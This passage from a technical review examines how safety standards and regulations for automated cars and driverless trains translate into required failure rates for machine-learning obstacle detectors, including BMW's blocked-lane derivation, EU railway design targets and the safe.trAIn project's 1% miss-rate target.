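Goldman and Tsotsos apply the figure to road vehicles as a whole and compare such limits with the best ImageNet classifiers, which have a top-5 error of about 0.01 per image. They acknowledge that many misclassifications would do no harm and that other parts of the car could catch some of them, but they argue that a classifier, like any component of a safety-critical system, must have a maximum failure rate.

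People have come to treat the hardware limit as a limit on all failures, which is an easy mistake to make. Chen and colleagues, for example, write that ISO 26262 allows automated vehicles no more than 10 FIT, and only the context makes clear that they mean hardware faults. A reader who saw only that sentence would think the limit covered classification errors too.

There are still good reasons to borrow the number. A pedestrian suffers the same injury whether the vehicle failed to detect them because of a flipped bit or a badly trained network. A vehicle also encounters images in an unpredictable order, so classification errors look random over many journeys, even if the same image always produces the same error. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (Werling and colleagues, from BMW and three partner organisations) treats the shortcomings of perception as random variables and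 compares its analysis with the fault trees that ISO 26262 uses for hardware.

But classification errors differ from hardware faults in ways that matter for safety. A particle that flips a bit affects only one car, but a network that cannot recognise a certain kind of obstacle has the same weakness in every car that runs it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help find the design problems behind the failures. The hardware limit also covers only faults that violate a safety requirement of the vehicle, whereas an error rate on test images includes mistakes that would never affect how the car drives.

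The analogy is therefore a fair rough guide to how rare dangerous failures should be in a critical function with no backup. However, ISO 26262 does not impose that rate as a limit on misclassified images, and using the analogy to set such a limit is misleading.

### Faultless systems that perceive badly

A camera system can work exactly as designed and still miss a cyclist against a low sun. ISO 26262 does little to address such cases, because it takes the specification of the vehicle's behaviour as given and covers only deviations from it. In an example from Werling and colleagues, the specification does not mention bad road surfaces, so hitting a pothole at full speed does not count as a malfunction, and nobody will derive a safety requirement from it.

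Adding the missing requirement does not always solve the problem. Suppose the specification requires the car to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre. Werling and colleagues note that no current perception system can do this every time, so intensive testing will always turn up violations. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve every error they find, which they could never finish doing for a perception system.

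ISO 21448 fills this gap by covering the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from poor performance, incomplete specifications and foreseeable misuse. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous or not (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). Engineers try to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The unknown ones are harder for selective prediction, because an obstacle of a type missing from the training data may get a high confidence score. Such a scenario stays unknown until a test or an accident reveals it.

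ISO 21448, unlike the software part of ISO 26262, allows some risk to remain if it is low enough. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) defines an acceptance criterion as an acceptable level of risk for the whole vehicle, and a validation target as a value that engineers use to argue that the vehicle meets this criterion. Engineers can also use the criterion to derive performance targets for individual parts, such as a limit on how often a sensor reports an object that does not exist.

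If a driver is supervising, the resulting limits can be loose. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a lane-keeping system could in theory jerk the wheel so hard that no driver could react, which is an ASIL D hazard. A simple limit on the steering force addresses this hazard without complex perception. The car could still drift slowly out of the lane, but the driver can correct that. An acceptable rate for this failure might be one in 1,000 hours, or 10⁻³ per hour, which is 100,000 times the hardware limit for ASIL D. Ordinary road tests can demonstrate such a rate.

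ISO 21448 can still require a risk assessment for an event rated QM under ISO 26262. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a hands-off driving feature that perception software might activate on an unsuitable road. They rated this event QM because the driver remains responsible for the car, but its severity was S2 and its controllability was C2, and ISO 21448 requires engineers to assess the remaining risk. An engineer who considered only the ASIL would have left the perception software out of the safety analysis.

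### Rejection as a way to meet a performance target

Patel and Jung tested a form of selective prediction within the ISO 21448 process. Their detector was a deep ensemble that detected cars in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It rejected detections on which its networks disagreed too much or had too little confidence. The performance target limited the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over the recorded frames, which is close to a selective error rate.

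Patel and Jung asked whether a threshold chosen under one condition would still meet the target under another. Counting every frame as an independent observation, they found that some thresholds failed when the distance changed from near to far or the weather changed from clear to rain. Some thresholds still met the target after such a change, but only by rejecting most of the correct detections.

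Frames from the same drive are not independent, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with whole recorded sequences as the unit. Neither dataset, KITTI or nuScenes, had enough sequences to show that the detector met any of the target limits. The data also could not show that any threshold failed.

The experiment also shows that the choice of target matters, because a threshold can lower the share of wrong detections while raising the number of misses. Rejected detections do not reach the software that plans the vehicle's path, so each correct detection that the threshold removes leaves a real car out of the plan. A low selective error rate is useful evidence against false alarms, but a detector that discards its uncertain detections needs a separate limit on misses.

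### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds and leaves open

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the other two standards to machine learning. Much of what can go wrong with a trained network lies in the training data and the software tools, so the focus of the safety work shifts to them. According to Patel and Jung, the document also covers AI systems that meet their safety requirements on only some of their possible inputs. Developers have to identify these cases and report them to the team that builds the surrounding system. For example, if a detector reaches its target in daylight but not at night, the vehicle's engineers need to know so that they can restrict night driving or add another sensor.

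Werling and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptance criterion into error rates or similar targets for the AI component. It refers to the other two standards for this step. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown for vehicles that drive without constant supervision, but they find it vague about how to do it. The current version of ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary its methods by integrity level, so developers cannot look up which methods ASIL B or ASIL D would require.

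### Choosing an acceptance criterion

Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that engineers use to decide how much risk is acceptable. GAMAB, a French acronym, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. A positive risk balance requires the safety benefits to outweigh any new risks. ALARP requires developers to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Minimal endogenous mortality compares the added risk with the death rate people face anyway. For automated cars, engineers usually make the comparison with human drivers.

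Werling and colleagues express a positive risk balance as a formula. If λ is the number of harmful events per hour and k is a safety factor greater than 1, the system must satisfy

k · λ(system) < λ(human drivers)

separately for deaths, for severe or fatal injuries, and for injuries of any severity. Their example assumes that a billion hours of manual driving lead to 10 deaths, 140 severe injuries and 750 light ones. The human rates are then 10⁻⁸ per hour for deaths, 1.5×10⁻⁷ for severe or fatal injuries and 9×10⁻⁷ for all injuries. With k = 2, the system could cause at most one death in 200 million hours.

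The required failure rate depends on which accidents and roads are compared. Werling and colleagues exclude collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. The human accident rate must also exclude such collisions, or the comparison will favour the machine. They also point out that restricting a system to easier conditions can make the criterion stricter, because people have fewer accidents in those conditions too.

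A developer can also aim for much more than human performance. Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, worked at Ford on systems that determine a car's position, and derived a failure limit from the safety of air travel. American roads had 1.18 deaths per 100 million miles in 2016. Commercial aviation had about 2.5×10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a rate nearly 50 times lower. Reid and colleagues took the aviation level as their goal and proceeded as follows:

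1. A fatal road crash kills 1.09 people on average, so the target becomes about 2×10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile, after rounding down.
2. About one failure in a hundred leads to a fatal crash, so the car may have 2×10⁻⁸ failures per mile.
3. Half of this goes to the mechanical and electrical parts of the vehicle and half to the automated driver, which leaves 10⁻⁸ failures per mile for each.

The figure of 10⁻⁸ appears again, but here it is a rate per mile and covers every failure of the automated driver, whatever the cause. At 30 miles per hour, it equals 3×10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

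Step 2 is the least certain because Reid and colleagues took the ratio from police-recorded crashes, which leave out many minor ones. They consider the ratio correct to within a factor of ten for most driving. The choice of goal affects the result even more. If the automated driver only had to match American drivers of 2016, the same steps would allow about 50 times as many failures.

### European and United Nations rules

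*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, and explicitly includes hazards from missed detections. A footnote in the 2022 text suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, for the whole vehicle, as an indicative criterion for bringing such systems to market, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars.

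The figure is not binding. A manufacturer may use other measures and methods if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment took effect on 24 March 2026, added provisions specific to automated valet parking and removed the limit on how many vehicles with this function can be approved.

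The footnote's 10⁻⁷ is a rate of deaths, while the ASIL D hardware limit of 10⁻⁸ is a rate of failures, so the two limits differ by more than a factor of ten. With Reid and colleagues' ratio of one fatal crash per hundred failures, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would allow roughly 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, a thousand times the hardware limit. The footnote's limit is still somewhat stricter than the American average of 2016, about 3.5×10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at 30 miles per hour.

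The regulation also sets requirements that are not failure rates. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in towns or on rural roads, for instance, must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact. A few successful tests can show that a vehicle is able to do this, but not that it fails in fewer than one encounter in a million.

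In June 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules require an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles after sale.

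These rules are not yet fully in force, although UN News expected them to take effect within about a month. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026) started a six-month objection period for draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

How to measure a competent driver's level of safety is still open to interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) includes a British proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply this level. They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly. With either method, they would still have to work out for themselves how often a pedestrian detector may fail.

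### BMW's derivation for a partly blocked lane

Werling and colleagues show how to derive a required failure rate. Their method supported the approval of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. Werling and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples for clarity and warn that some are unrealistic, so the result illustrates the method and is not BMW's actual requirement.

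In the example, the car is following another vehicle in a traffic jam. The vehicle ahead swerves around a third one that has stopped partly in the lane. If the automated car simply carries on, it hits the stationary vehicle. The risk from this scenario is

deaths per hour = encounters per hour × chance of failure × chance of collision × chance of death

The inputs are as follows:

- The car meets a partly blocked lane once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour.
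- If the system does not react, a collision is certain, so the chance of collision is 1.
- One such collision in ten is fatal, so the chance of death is 0.1.
- This scenario may cause at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, which is a tenth of the human rate for all fatal accidents in their earlier example.

Without any reaction from the system, there would be 0.02 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 deaths per hour, or one every 500 hours. To stay within the budget, the chance of failure must be no higher than

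10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5×10⁻⁷

The system may fail in at most one of every two million encounters. This probability of failure on demand applies to the whole chain from the sensors to the brakes, so perception alone has to be at least as reliable. BMW addresses this by having three different types of sensor vote on whether to brake.

The case is only ASIL B, despite this strict limit. Severity and controllability are in their highest classes, S3 and C3, but exposure is only E2, which gives a sum of 8. The ASIL determines how rigorously engineers have to develop the hardware and software, while the failure probability determines how well the finished system must perform on the road. Under the general safety standard, the strictest integrity level covers failure probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand, and the limit here, 5×10⁻⁷, is 20 times lower than the bottom of that range.

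Converting the limit to hours gives 0.02 × 5×10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. This equals the hardware limit for ASIL D, but only because the example uses round numbers. It is ten times stricter than the hardware limit for ASIL B, the level in this case.

The same formula can also set no limit on the failure rate. In another example, a tree falls onto the motorway between the automated car and the vehicle ahead. Werling and colleagues estimate that this would happen to a car about 6×10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the system never reacted and one collision in ten caused severe injuries, the rate would be 6×10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour. They consider that acceptable, so the system could meet the criterion without detecting any fallen trees.

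Between these extremes, the limit changes in proportion to each input. The table varies the blocked-lane example with hypothetical values:

| Assumption | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Original example | 5×10⁻⁷ |
| Budget of 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a tenth of the EU figure | 5×10⁻⁶ |
| One collision in 100 is fatal | 5×10⁻⁶ |
| One encounter every 5,000 hours | 5×10⁻⁵ |
| All three changes together | 5×10⁻³ |

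A failure rate of 5×10⁻³, or 0.5%, no longer looks out of reach for selective prediction. The best ImageNet network in Galil and colleagues' comparison had an error rate of about 0.5% when it classified 47% of images and abstained on the rest. However, a car takes many images during one encounter and must also do something sensible when the classifier abstains. The limit for injuries may also be stricter than the limit for deaths. If half of these rarer collisions injured someone, and the allowed injury rate were 9×10⁻⁸ per hour, a tenth of the human rate in BMW's example, the system could fail in at most 9×10⁻⁴ of encounters.

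Some hazards are continuous. A car that follows a truck for an hour has to keep its distance the whole time, and a failure at any moment can cause a crash. For these hazards, Werling and colleagues replace the number of encounters with the share of driving time spent in the situation, and the limit becomes a rate per hour. Suppose the car spends half its time behind another vehicle, one failure in five leads to a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. A budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour then allows 10⁻⁹ / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁷ failures per hour of following.

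Both versions multiply averages, so they can understate the risk when one cause, such as high speed, affects several steps. The collision model of Oboril and colleagues has the same weakness. Werling and colleagues recommend cautious estimates in such cases, or splitting the scenario into narrower ones. In their later analysis, they also record the distance at which each sensor recognises the obstacle, instead of treating detection as a simple success or failure. A late detection may still allow the car to brake enough to prevent a death, even though it would count as a complete failure in an error rate based only on hits and misses.

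## How required failure rates are derived for railways

Railway standards, like the standards for cars, set no error rate for an image classifier. Engineers start from a hazard, such as a train running towards an undetected obstacle, and work out how often it can be allowed to occur. For obstacle detection on driverless trains, this has led to limits as different as one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one missed obstacle in a hundred.

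### From hazard to integrity level

Two European standards govern most of this work. EN 50126 describes how to manage safety over the life of a railway system. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and specifies the contents of the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), a report for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, concludes that both standards still apply to the functions of a train as a whole when some of its components use machine learning.

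The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Define the system and list its functions.
2. Identify the hazards that a failure of each function could cause.
3. Decide how much risk is acceptable, and derive a tolerable hazard rate for each hazard.
4. Divide that rate among the functions whose failure could cause the hazard.
5. Look up the safety integrity level (SIL) that corresponds to each function's share.

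Suppose that collisions with obstacles may cause at most 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per hour, and that one in ten failures to react to an obstacle kills someone. The tolerable hazard rate is then 10⁻⁸ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a failure of either the detector or the braking command could cause the hazard, and each gets half of this rate, the detector may fail dangerously at most 5×10⁻⁸ times per hour, which falls in SIL 3.

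| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

EN 50129 uses only the hourly rates. The figures per demand come from the general safety standard, IEC 61508, where they apply only to functions needed no more than once a year. Engineers often quote only the upper end of a range, so they describe a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour as SIL 3 and 10⁻⁵ per hour as SIL 1.

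As with the ASILs for cars, the integrity level also determines how rigorously engineers have to develop the software. This is a serious obstacle for neural networks because, as Röhrig points out, artificial intelligence and machine learning are "not recommended" at any level from SIL 1 to SIL 4 in EN 50716, the railway software standard. The reason given in the standard is that the field is still developing and has no generally accepted way to verify such software.

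Developers may still use a neural network if they can justify it for the specific application. They can borrow methods from other documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 for cars. But Röhrig notes that they would have to show case by case that these methods are effective enough for the SIL in question, because no standard package of measures exists. A developer who reduces a detector's error rate through abstention would therefore need to justify that measure from scratch.

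### Three ways to accept a risk

Step 3 of the procedure, deciding how much risk is acceptable, follows European law. Regulation 402/2013 sets out a common safety method for significant changes to a railway, and replacing the driver with a machine is clearly one. The method allows three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable: applying a code of practice, comparing the system with a reference system, and estimating the risk explicitly.

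The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF) commissioned the ATO-Risk (automatic train operation) study to find out how these principles apply to driverless trains. Braband, Kinas and colleagues, from Siemens Mobility, TÜV Rheinland, the Technical University of Berlin and the DZSF, describe the study in the proceedings edited by Oetting and Milius (2023), *Tagungsband Scientific Railway Signalling Symposium 2023*.

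A code of practice must be generally recognised in the railway sector, relevant to the hazard and available to the independent assessor. If such a code covers a hazard, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. Fire detection on driverless trains is a simple case, because a European fire protection standard specifies where a train without trained staff needs detectors.

ATO-Risk also applied this principle to some people on the track. German law prohibits unauthorised people from entering railway land and gives trains priority at level crossings. Braband and colleagues treat these laws as codes of practice for the risk to trespassers, so trespassers do not affect the detector's required performance. They still recommend detecting trespassers as well as possible. Children, people with disabilities and people who have slipped down an embankment do require an explicit risk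 analysis. Excluding trespassers can make the calculated requirement less strict, although a camera has to recognise a human figure in either case.

For trains entering a station, the study relied on a code of practice for driverless metros, which Nuremberg has applied since 2008. The code's requirements correspond to SIL 1, or at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. The test object is a ball 30 centimetres across, and the detector may ignore anything smaller. The code does not cover trains that pass a platform without stopping, because metro trains do not do this at main-line speeds.

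The second principle, comparison with a reference system, allows a new system to adopt the safety level of an existing one. The existing system must have proved acceptably safe in use, have similar functions and interfaces, and operate under similar conditions. Tagiew and Balaji argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) that a human driver can serve as such a system. The machine does not need to do everything a driver can, because the regulation only requires their functions to be similar.

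The comparison is simplest for a system that relies on ordinary colour cameras, which experts regard as similar to the human eye. A system with different inputs must still be at least as safe as the driver, but its developers must show this using another reference system or one of the other two principles. This could affect most practical designs, because developers often combine cameras with lidar.

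Engineers use explicit risk estimation for hazards that neither of the other principles covers. They estimate how often a hazard will occur and how much harm it will do, taking existing safety measures into account.

### What 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ per hour apply to

The best-known numerical limits for railways belong to this third principle. They come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015), which amended the common safety method and calls them harmonised design targets:

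- If a failure could credibly lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically affects many people and kills several, a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour is low enough.
- If it could credibly lead directly to a critical accident, which typically affects very few people and kills at least one, a rate of at most 10⁻⁷ is low enough.

Engineers may stop reducing a risk once they meet these targets. A country cannot demand stricter targets before recognising another country's approval, except through a national rule that preserves an existing level of safety. The targets apply to failures of electrical and electronic functions. Under the regulation, they cannot be used as targets for a country's whole railway or for purely mechanical equipment.

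A less demanding target is acceptable if the failure does not lead directly to the accident and other measures, called barriers, keep the overall level of safety the same. A barrier, such as a fence that keeps people off the track, can be technical, operational or organisational, but it must lie outside the system under assessment. The regulation also permits a less demanding target for a specific hazard if the developer can show that it will maintain the country's existing level of safety.

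The choice between the two targets for obstacle detection depends on the obstacle. Hitting one person is a critical accident, which suggests a target of 10⁻⁷. Hitting a fallen rock could derail a passenger train and cause a catastrophic accident, which suggests 10⁻⁹. It is also debatable whether a missed obstacle leads "directly" to an accident. The regulation defines "directly" to mean that no additional failure has to occur. A rockfall is not obviously a failure, but a car may be on a level crossing because its driver or a barrier failed.

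Besides meeting the numerical target, developers must control systematic failures, using processes from recognised standards. The regulation defines a systematic failure as one that occurs repeatedly under particular inputs or environmental conditions. A detector that regularly misses dark objects at dusk fits this definition. Even if tests showed a miss rate below the target, the developers would still need an accepted process for finding and controlling such weaknesses. According to EN 50716, machine learning lacks such a process.

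### How far apart the requirements lie

Engineers working on driverless freight trains have set a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for obstacle detection, which corresponds to SIL 3. The German research project safe.trAIn instead allowed the detector on a driverless regional train to miss 1% of obstacles. The table compares these limits with the others described so far.

| Failure or function | Basis | Limit |
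|---|---|---|
| Failure that can directly cause a catastrophic accident | EU design target | 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Failure that can directly cause a critical accident | EU design target | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Obstacle detection on a driverless freight train | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Detection of people on the track as a train enters a station | Metro code of practice, SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Obstacle detection on a driverless regional train | Comparison with a driver | 1% of demands |

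The limits for the freight train and the regional train would be equally strict for a train that met an obstacle once every 100,000 operating hours. For trains that meet obstacles more often, the 1% limit is more lenient. The 1% limit is also the only one in the table that is similar to the error rates measured for selective prediction.

### Tracing the 1% target to ATO-Risk

Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, a presentation by the project's Siemens coordinator, sets out the reasoning behind the target. It has four premises:

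1. The common safety method accepts the driver as a reference system, so the machine has to be "overall as good as driver".
2. Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, so the probability of failure on demand is a better measure than an hourly rate.
3. A driver fails in about 1% of such encounters.
4. The machine's probability of failure on demand equals 1 − recall, where recall is the share of obstacles that it detects.

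In the standard notation, TP (true positives) is the number of obstacles detected and FN (false negatives) the number missed, so

probability of failure on demand = 1 − TP / (TP + FN) = FN / (TP + FN).

A detector that misses 10 of 1,000 obstacles would just meet the target. Zeller explains that the project would measure recall on scenarios with known correct answers.

The third premise draws on ATO-Risk. Zeller attributes the figure of 1% to that study "and further analysis", but does not show the calculation. ATO-Risk derived its safety requirements as hourly rates. It used a German method that sorts possible accidents into severity classes, takes barriers into account and uses a matrix to determine the tolerable failure rate. Braband and colleagues chose this method because Germany lacked the data for a fully quantitative analysis. They estimated human error separately to check that the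 results would not lower today's level of safety.

They used two methods for this check. One comes from a 1993 dissertation by Albrecht Hinzen and assigns an error probability based on the type of task, the working conditions and the level of stress. For a driver reacting to a clearly recognisable obstacle under stress, it gives 0.2%. Braband and colleagues halved this to 0.1%. Hinzen had deliberately assumed rather high error rates, which is cautious when a safety case relies on a driver to prevent an accident, but makes the requirement more lenient when a machine has to match the driver.

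The other method, RARA, comes from the British railways and also covers errors of perception. It starts from a basic error rate for the type of task and increases it for conditions such as shift work, lack of supervision and very little time to react. For the same clearly recognisable obstacle, it gives an error rate of 0.29% to 0.86%. The target of 1% is slightly above the highest estimate for such an obstacle.

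The estimates are much higher if the driver cannot tell at once whether an object is a relevant obstacle. RARA then gives error probabilities of up to 1, while Hinzen's method gives results up to a hundred times lower. Braband and colleagues consider RARA more realistic here because Hinzen's method largely ignores errors of perception.

Drivers' overall failure rate therefore depends on the mix of clear and unclear obstacles. Suppose 80% of obstacles are clear and drivers fail on 0.5% of them, while the other 20% are unclear and drivers fail on half. Their overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.4%. Under these assumptions, a machine that missed 1% of all obstacles would be about ten times better than a driver. If nearly all obstacles were clear, the same machine could be slightly worse than a driver.

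The fourth premise is also ambiguous when a detector can abstain. A detector might detect 960 of 1,000 obstacles, abstain on 32 and miss 8. If the train brakes whenever the detector abstains, only the 8 misses count as failures, and the failure rate is 0.8%. If abstentions count as misses, the rate is 4% and the detector fails to meet the target. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a detector that reported an obstacle in every image would have perfect recall even though the train could never run.

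### The driver as a standard

The best argument for comparing the machine with a driver is that much of the uncertainty cancels out. Let N be the number of obstacles a train meets per hour and h the average harm if nobody reacts. Requiring the machine to cause no more harm than the driver means

N · p(machine) · h ≤ N · p(driver) · h

which simplifies to p(machine) ≤ p(driver). Engineers no longer need to know how often trains meet obstacles or how many people die as a result. With an hourly limit, if the estimate of N is wrong by a factor of ten, the permitted miss rate is too. The common safety method requires explicit risk estimates to be robust against minor changes in their assumptions, which is difficult to achieve with so little data on obstacles.

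The comparison also does not depend on the technology used and is easy to explain to the public. It guarantees that removing the driver will not make the railway more dangerous, as long as the driver's performance is known and the machine faces the same conditions.

That performance is poorly known, however. Tagiew and Balaji note that railway operators are reluctant to publish records of human error and rarely do. Tagiew and Balaji released 711 measurements from two simulator studies with 43 qualified drivers. The simulated trains ran at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared about 800 metres ahead, and the drivers had to sound the horn when they saw one.

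The data show how quickly drivers react but not how often they fail to, because neither the project report nor the cleaned data include the number of cubes that drivers missed. Even with that number, a sample of this size would give only a rough estimate. For example, 7 misses in 711 trials would be a rate of about 1%, but would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 2%. The drivers also knew that cubes would appear, and on some routes they met eight in about half an hour. A real driver may go for months without seeing an obstacle, and so could be much less attentive.

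Tagiew and Balaji cite a study of accident records from an undisclosed European region between January 2022 and January 2024. It found that drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% across all conditions. On this measure, drivers fail in about 72% of cases in good visibility and 88% across all conditions, compared with the 1% that safe.trAIn assumed.

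Both figures can be right because they measure different things. A driver may notice an obstacle but too late to avoid hitting it. In Japanese accident statistics, the median distance at which drivers noticed a fallen tree was 60 metres. A train that brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared needs about 480 metres to stop from 100 km/h. Even if the driver reacted instantly to a tree 60 metres ahead, the train would still hit it at about 94 km/h.

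A machine could therefore avoid collisions as well as the driver does while missing most obstacles, or detect 99% of obstacles and prevent hardly any collisions. A meaningful target has to specify how far away the detector must recognise an obstacle, and under what conditions. In German field experiments, people saw a low-contrast rectangle of 2 square metres at a median distance of 500 metres, but at less than 60 metres at night.

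Data from other countries may not apply, because a reference system must operate under similar conditions. Rosic, Stamenkovic and colleagues based their proposed criteria for obstacle detection on a survey of Serbian drivers and on accident statistics. It is also unclear which driver to use as the reference. ATO-Risk used an average driver so that the results would reflect the railway as a whole, but a regulator could reasonably expect a new machine to match a good one.

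The driver's performance is a sensible minimum standard, since replacing drivers with something worse would be hard to justify. The case for setting it at a 1% failure rate is much weaker. That figure fits the estimates for clearly visible obstacles, but those estimates come from general models of human error, which differ by a factor of three to nine even in this simple case.

### What safe.trAIn built

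Siemens led the project, which had 16 partners and ran from January 2022 to March 2025. The partners designed a perception system with two safety objectives: to detect people on the track and to detect objects heavy enough to injure passengers in a collision, such as trees, rocks and cars. The first objective includes trespassers, whom ATO-Risk left out of its requirements. Zeller expects the public would probably not accept driverless trains if trespassers were left out.

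The system uses cameras and lidar, and locates the train with satellite positioning and a digital map. Only some of its detectors use machine learning. The partners tested it in a virtual test field, a simulation where they could repeat scenarios. They also wrote an example safety case based on development processes, redundancy, testing, monitoring during operation, and an understanding of why the system reaches its results.

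The monitoring tool PROWL detects novel objects by storing typical image features for every kind of object the system is supposed to recognize and flagging anything that does not resemble them. In a demonstration, it correctly flagged a shopping cart and a signal box, which were not among those kinds. It can also flag a known object if important features are hidden, for example a person in an unusual pose. This form of novelty rejection does not depend on the classifier's confidence.

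The system did not meet its functional requirements. According to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, a report by another inspection company in the project, the main shortfall was in detection range, which was supposed to be 600 metres. At the braking rate assumed above, a train could stop within that distance from about 110 km/h. With a shorter range, the train has to run more slowly or it will hit some obstacles it has detected, even if the system's recall is high.

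TÜV NORD also found that the safety evidence was less mature than for conventional software. It considers the general approach suitable but wants more thorough proof that the individual safety measures work. The project did not examine whether the software tools used for training were fit for purpose, although faults in these tools can introduce hard-to-find errors into the network. Missing test data delayed the work, and Röhrig reports that the final safety case was only available towards the end of the project.

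Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, went through a list of about 20 known weaknesses of machine learning and asked whether the project could show that each was under control. Existing methods were available for many of them, including overfitting and inaccurate labels. Several remained open, including these three:

- Nobody could show that results from synthetic images carry over to real ones.
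- The project had no sufficient method for finding rare and difficult situations and proving that the detector handles them.
- The project did not demonstrate that the system's uncertainty was under control, which would require a reliable way of monitoring it during operation.

The last of these matters most for selective prediction, which can reject an error only if the system marks that prediction as uncertain. In the design Zeller describes, the detectors pass uncertainty estimates to the component that combines their results, but the partners had only partly implemented this.

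### Standards and trials up to 2026

The project also produced two German specifications. DIN DKE SPEC 99004 provides a way to define the conditions under which a railway AI system may operate, and DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines basic terms, according to *Safe.trAIn* by Fraunhofer IKS, the research institute that led work on the safety case. The final report of the German standards institute DIN, also titled *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025), presents both as a basis for future standards. Neither fills the gap left by EN 50716, which still recommends against machine learning at every SIL.

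A further specification, DIN SPEC 91516, is meant to describe human performance as a basis for requirements on automated trains. Tagiew and Balaji listed it as forthcoming in 2025 and hope their simulator data will help turn it into a full standard with numerical targets. The DZSF has also commissioned work on adapting scenario-based testing from cars to trains. That work was still in progress in May 2026.

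Trials on open lines have begun. *D38.4* (2026), a report from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, describes tests with a converted passenger train between Hengelo and Enschede in the Netherlands, on a line with a 125 km/h speed limit. Between June and September 2025, the train completed 49 runs in fully automatic mode, covering about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes. Every run had a safety driver on board, and staff at a centre in Utrecht could take over remotely. Most runs took place in daylight and in dry or slightly wet weather.

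These tests show that the whole chain of functions can work on a real line. They provide very little evidence about rare failures, since the total running time was about a millionth of the 10 million hours that correspond to a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. They also did not amount to approval for regular service without a driver. As of September 2025, Röhrig knew of no obstacle detection system that completely replaced a driver.

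Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) assigns SILs to functions of automated trains other than perception, which it leaves to a separate analysis. The assignments take existing barriers into account. The results still have to go into the common system specification. The safety team expected this to take a lot of time and did not know whether anyone had planned it or set aside resources for it.

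## From errors per image to failures per hour

An error rate of 0.1% per image can be billions of times too high or ten times better than required, depending on how it is converted into a failure rate per hour or per encounter.

### Multiplying by the number of images

The most direct way to convert errors per image to failures per hour is to multiply the error rate by the number of images per hour. A camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If the classifier gets 0.1% of them wrong, it makes 36 errors an hour, which is 3.6 billion times a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. To meet that limit, it could misclassify at most one image in 3.6 trillion.

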